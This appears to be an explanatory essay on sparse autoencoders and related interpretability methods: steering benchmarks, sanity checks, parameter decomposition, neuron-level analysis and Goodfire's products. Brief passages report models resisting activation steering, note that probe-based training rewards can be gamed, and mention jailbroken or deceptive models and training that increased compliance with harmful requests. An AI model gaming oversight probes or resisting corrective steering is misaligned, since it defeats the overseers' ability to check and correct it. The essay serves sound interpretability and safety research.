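An SAE might contain good steering directions that people miss, because its labels describe the text that activates each feature, not the effect of turning the feature up. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it. To tell them apart, they turn up a feature on a neutral prompt and check whether words associated with that feature become more likely. Features with a high "output score" on this test steer better.

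Sprejer's first test suggests that feature selection may have mattered for Goodfire's tool as well. He also had Llama 3.3 70B choose three features from the ten that Ember's search ranked as most relevant. On the larger model, steering with these features beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, although both methods used the same SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen made the most direct defence of SAEs in May 2026. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. If a feature was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", it became a candidate for that label. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the websites, these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA. Randomly chosen features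 with their original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

This shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that an SAE contains a good feature for any concept a safety team might need. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that matched best, whereas AxBench started from a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts may also have been easier, since prompting did better on them too. The LoRA figure came from AxBench's concepts, so it isn't directly comparable. Their method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main advantages of SAEs over DiffMean.

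Prompting still beat the relabelled features overall. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote that the comparison "can seem unfair" because developers train language models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to treat the gap as a measure of how well SAEs capture concepts. But prompting is still the right baseline for choosing a tool to control a model, because the model can already follow instructions.

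Their results also help separate bad labels from damage done by the edit. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the labels were largely right. The remaining gap must therefore have come mainly from fluency and following instructions, which an edit can damage. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in production.

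SAEs with more interpretable features do not necessarily steer better either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well descriptions of its features predicted where those features would be active, then measured steering with AxBench's method. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about 0.30. This roughly means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

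Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next token. Depending on the model, average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. A feature with a clear and accurate label may therefore still be a poor way to change behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same features to understand a model and control it.

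Selecting features can also raise the average steering score by leaving out concepts that are hard to steer. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring scores at different levels of coverage, the share of AxBench's concepts that a filter keeps. In its method, a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and how it affects the output. This scored 23% higher than using every feature, which scored only 0.14.

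### Steering when instructions fail

All these tests use a cooperative model and a harmless task. Safety teams need alternatives to prompting mainly when instructions fail, for example because a user has jailbroken the model or because it is deceptive. A reader of *Mind the Coherence Gap* suggested that steering might be harder to override than a prompt, because it acts throughout the answer, while later text can override a prompt, as in prompt injection attacks. None of the comparisons above tested this.

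Some evidence suggests that a model can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while turning up an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, they turned up a feature for body positions while Llama 3.3 70B was explaining probability. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability while the feature was still turned up. Llama 3.3 70B recovered this way in 3.8% of its answers, and four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time.

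When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to return to the topic after straying from it, the 70B model's rate rose to 14.8%. A prompt can therefore weaken the effect of steering, at least when the steering is irrelevant to the task. It is still unknown whether a model would resist steering meant to make it refuse harmful requests.

Steering is also sensitive to how it is set up. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak edits did little, strong ones made text incoherent, and the right strength differed from feature to feature. Goodfire had trained its SAE for the 70B model on activations from layer 50, but McKenzie's team got better results by applying the SAE's directions at layer 33. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs, but found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They concluded that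 current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

Researchers can still use steering to check what a feature does, as Anthropic did when it suppressed a feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see whether the model would behave worse. Because an edit can disrupt a model in many ways, such experiments need a comparison with other features. McKenzie and colleagues made this comparison when they looked for features involved in the 70B model's recoveries. The model restarted its answers 25% less often when they switched off 26 candidate features, but no less often when they switched off random ones.

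## Which methods has Goodfire turned to, and has it given up SAEs?

Goodfire no longer offers the SAE service it launched with, but it still uses and studies SAEs. In April 2025, it wrote in a note on the Ember launch announcement that Ember had become a general-purpose platform for interpreting many kinds of AI models, and that the SAE tools for Llama were an early application. In February 2026, it added a note to its first SAE post that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Goodfire gave no reason in either note, so it is unclear whether the critiques of SAEs played any part.

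Goodfire's main product is now Silico, a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. According to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Balsam, it began as an internal tool and costs businesses $1,000 per user per month. Silico covers a wider range of techniques than the original Ember. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises to "decompose your model into interpretable features" but doesn't specify SAEs as the method.

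### Are SAE features the network's own parts?

The detection and steering experiments tested whether SAEs are useful. Researchers also doubt whether SAE features correspond to anything the model uses. If they don't, a clearly labeled feature may reflect the SAE more than the model.

This is hard to check on a real model because nobody knows its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, treated these as the true features, and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a true feature as found if one of the SAE's directions pointed nearly the same way.

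TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, found 99.9% of the true features when all of them were equally common. The other three designs found almost none, even though they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%. All four now accounted for about 71% of the variation.

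An SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Strengths of (0, 0.5, 5) and (3, 4.5, 0) both rebuild the activation (3, 4.5) exactly, so we can't tell from a perfect reconstruction which features produced the activation.

In the realistic version, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. This is a problem for discovery, because an auditor may be looking for something a model rarely does. However, the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real concepts.

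Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the partly random versions should do much worse. Their headline results were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
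| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in predicting from a label which texts activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the random versions look better than they are. The best reconstruction and editing results came from a version whose directions started out random but could change during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) That leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A purely random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically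 have a similarity of about 0.02 with the concept.

When the directions were completely fixed at random, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so training does learn directions that matter for those tasks. But this SAE still scored 0.70 at detecting concepts from a single feature, the same as a fully trained SAE with the same number of active features. An SAE with 73,728 features will contain some that match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

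### Splitting the weights

One alternative is to take apart a network's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq, later the lead author of Goodfire's work on this, complained that SAEs lost too much of the model. He estimated that passing a language model's residual stream through one of the best SAEs of the time made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

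Another, more basic argument for looking at weights is that they carry out the computation, while activations are only its results on particular inputs. Patterns in the activations can therefore come from the data as well as from the network. If two topics often appear together in the training text, an SAE may learn a shared feature for them even if the network handles them separately.

Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, in June 2025. The method, stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each grid of weights W as a sum of simple parts:

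W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part does one small job: it measures how far the incoming activation points along its direction v, and writes that amount of its direction u. Many different sums give the same W, so the method looks for parts that the network can mostly do without on any one input:

1. For each input, a small helper network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. The software multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
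3. It runs the network with these altered weights and compares the output with the original.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the helper network so that the parts add up to W, the output barely changes, and the importances are as low as possible.

Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second, and its inputs are nearly always (1, 0) or (0, 1). It can be split into a doubling part and a tripling part. For the input (1, 0), only the doubling part matters, because removing the tripling part leaves the output at (2, 0). Another split has one part that outputs (1, 1.5) times the sum of the coordinates and one that outputs (1, −1.5) times the first coordinate minus the second. These parts also add up to the original layer, but both are needed for either input, so the method favors the split into doubling and tripling.

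The parts have to add up to the original weights, so this approach doesn't leave out some of what it is supposed to explain, as SAEs do. It still assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few parts matter for each input, and someone still has to work out what each part does. The 2025 work tested the method on toy networks, where researchers could tell what the right parts were. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026.

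### Reading the neurons directly

A simpler alternative is to go back to neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. A neuron adds a fixed direction, wᵢ, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, aᵢ. The neurons in one layer together add:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

This is the same kind of sum that an SAE's decoder computes from its features, but the neurons are part of the model, so the sum is exact and nobody has to train a second network. The objection to using neurons was always that they had too many unrelated functions to be interpretable.

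Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including him, misread some of the early evidence for this. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but when he retrained the model with more modern design choices, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room, the small versions should have done so the most, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

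Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases in language models by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs that develop from its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think its jobs were unrelated. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

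In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, supported the essay with experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than their others.

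AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. But Korznikov's partly random SAE features scored 87% on a similar test, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on its description. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.

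Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had already found in January 2026 that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Arora and Wu also led AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs steered badly.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A label based only on these unrelated inputs would not include this effect, and an automatic description of the neuron did not mention "John".

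In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested whether neurons chosen without labelled examples are useful for safety work. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. DeepMind similarly found that trained classifiers usually outperform SAEs when labels are available. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Someone without labels can use neurons without first training an SAE.

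### How far do the neuron results go?

Cammarata's essay drew both praise and sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of where the field stands.

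The experiments published since then partly answer Potts. Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis, and Tigges and colleagues tested some of it. The experiments don't answer Hilton, because someone could describe every neuron in a model correctly and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a plan or a lie.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, so there was more to explain. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in their mixture-of-experts model. Neither figure measures how readable the neurons are.

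A 2.9% rise in loss may not be small, either. Bushnaq criticized SAEs because a modest-looking rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in the computing power used for training. That criticism applies equally to a model with most of its neuron activity removed. The neurons' weak activations may carry details that matter in rare cases, which are the cases auditors worry about.

If the neuron results hold up, they undermine the original reason for building SAEs, which was that neurons were too tangled to study. SAEs could still be useful, though. Goodfire's language model SAEs worked mainly on the residual stream, which combines contributions from many neurons and other parts of the model. Even if neurons are readable, a concept can be spread over several of them, and an SAE might collect it into one convenient feature. But the neurons could also be grouped directly, which requires no new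 network and leaves nothing out.

### From steering models to shaping their training

Goodfire has also changed when it intervenes. Ember adjusted a finished model while it ran, but *Understand and debug your AI model* describes Goodfire's aim of using interpretability to guide training. For example, *Features as Rewards*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, uses probes on a model's internals to provide rewards during training that are meant to reduce hallucinations. The obvious risk is that the model learns to score well on the probes without becoming more truthful.

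Another example is predicting what a dataset will teach a model before training. Developers often train models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, describes first running these pairs through a model and recording which concepts it computes for each response. Differences in these concepts between preferred and rejected responses indicate what training will strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model later learned.

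Goodfire tried this mostly on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs from the research institute Ai2. Training on Dolci made models better overall but also more willing to answer harmful requests, particularly ones presented as fiction. Goodfire traced this to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Correcting for those pairs kept the general improvement without the loss of safety. Goodfire could only partly remove two other problems, made-up web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions.

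It also found a group of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which the training had made the model prone to writing. Ai2 noted in September 2026 that the method revealed this without anyone having to define the behaviour in advance. This makes it a good example of discovery. To check the method against a known answer, Goodfire also added mentions of goblins to the data until about half of the trained model's responses mentioned them, then found and removed the effect.

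Goodfire does not compare its method with simpler ways of searching the data. It argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn from it, but gives no figures for how accurate such guesses are. The comparison matters because text search did well in Marks's auditing game and sometimes explained changes in Claude that SAE features could not.

### Where Goodfire still uses SAEs

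*Predictive Data Debugging* refers to "concepts" without specifying whether an SAE extracts them. Goodfire did use SAEs for a live steering demonstration in the Latent Space interview of February 2026, the same month it deprecated the SAE API. It steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, using features it had found with SAEs and labelled with language models. One feature made the model write in Gen Z slang.

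Goodfire's research page also lists *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from May 2026, and an earlier paper on how SAEs scale when concepts form curved shapes, known as manifolds. For example, language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. Each SAE feature is a single straight direction, so an SAE may need several to cover the circle, and their separate labels can hide that they belong together. The curve also matters for controlling a model, because moving its activations in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the circle, through activations that the model may never produce by itself. Another Goodfire paper from May 2026, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes steering along the curve instead.
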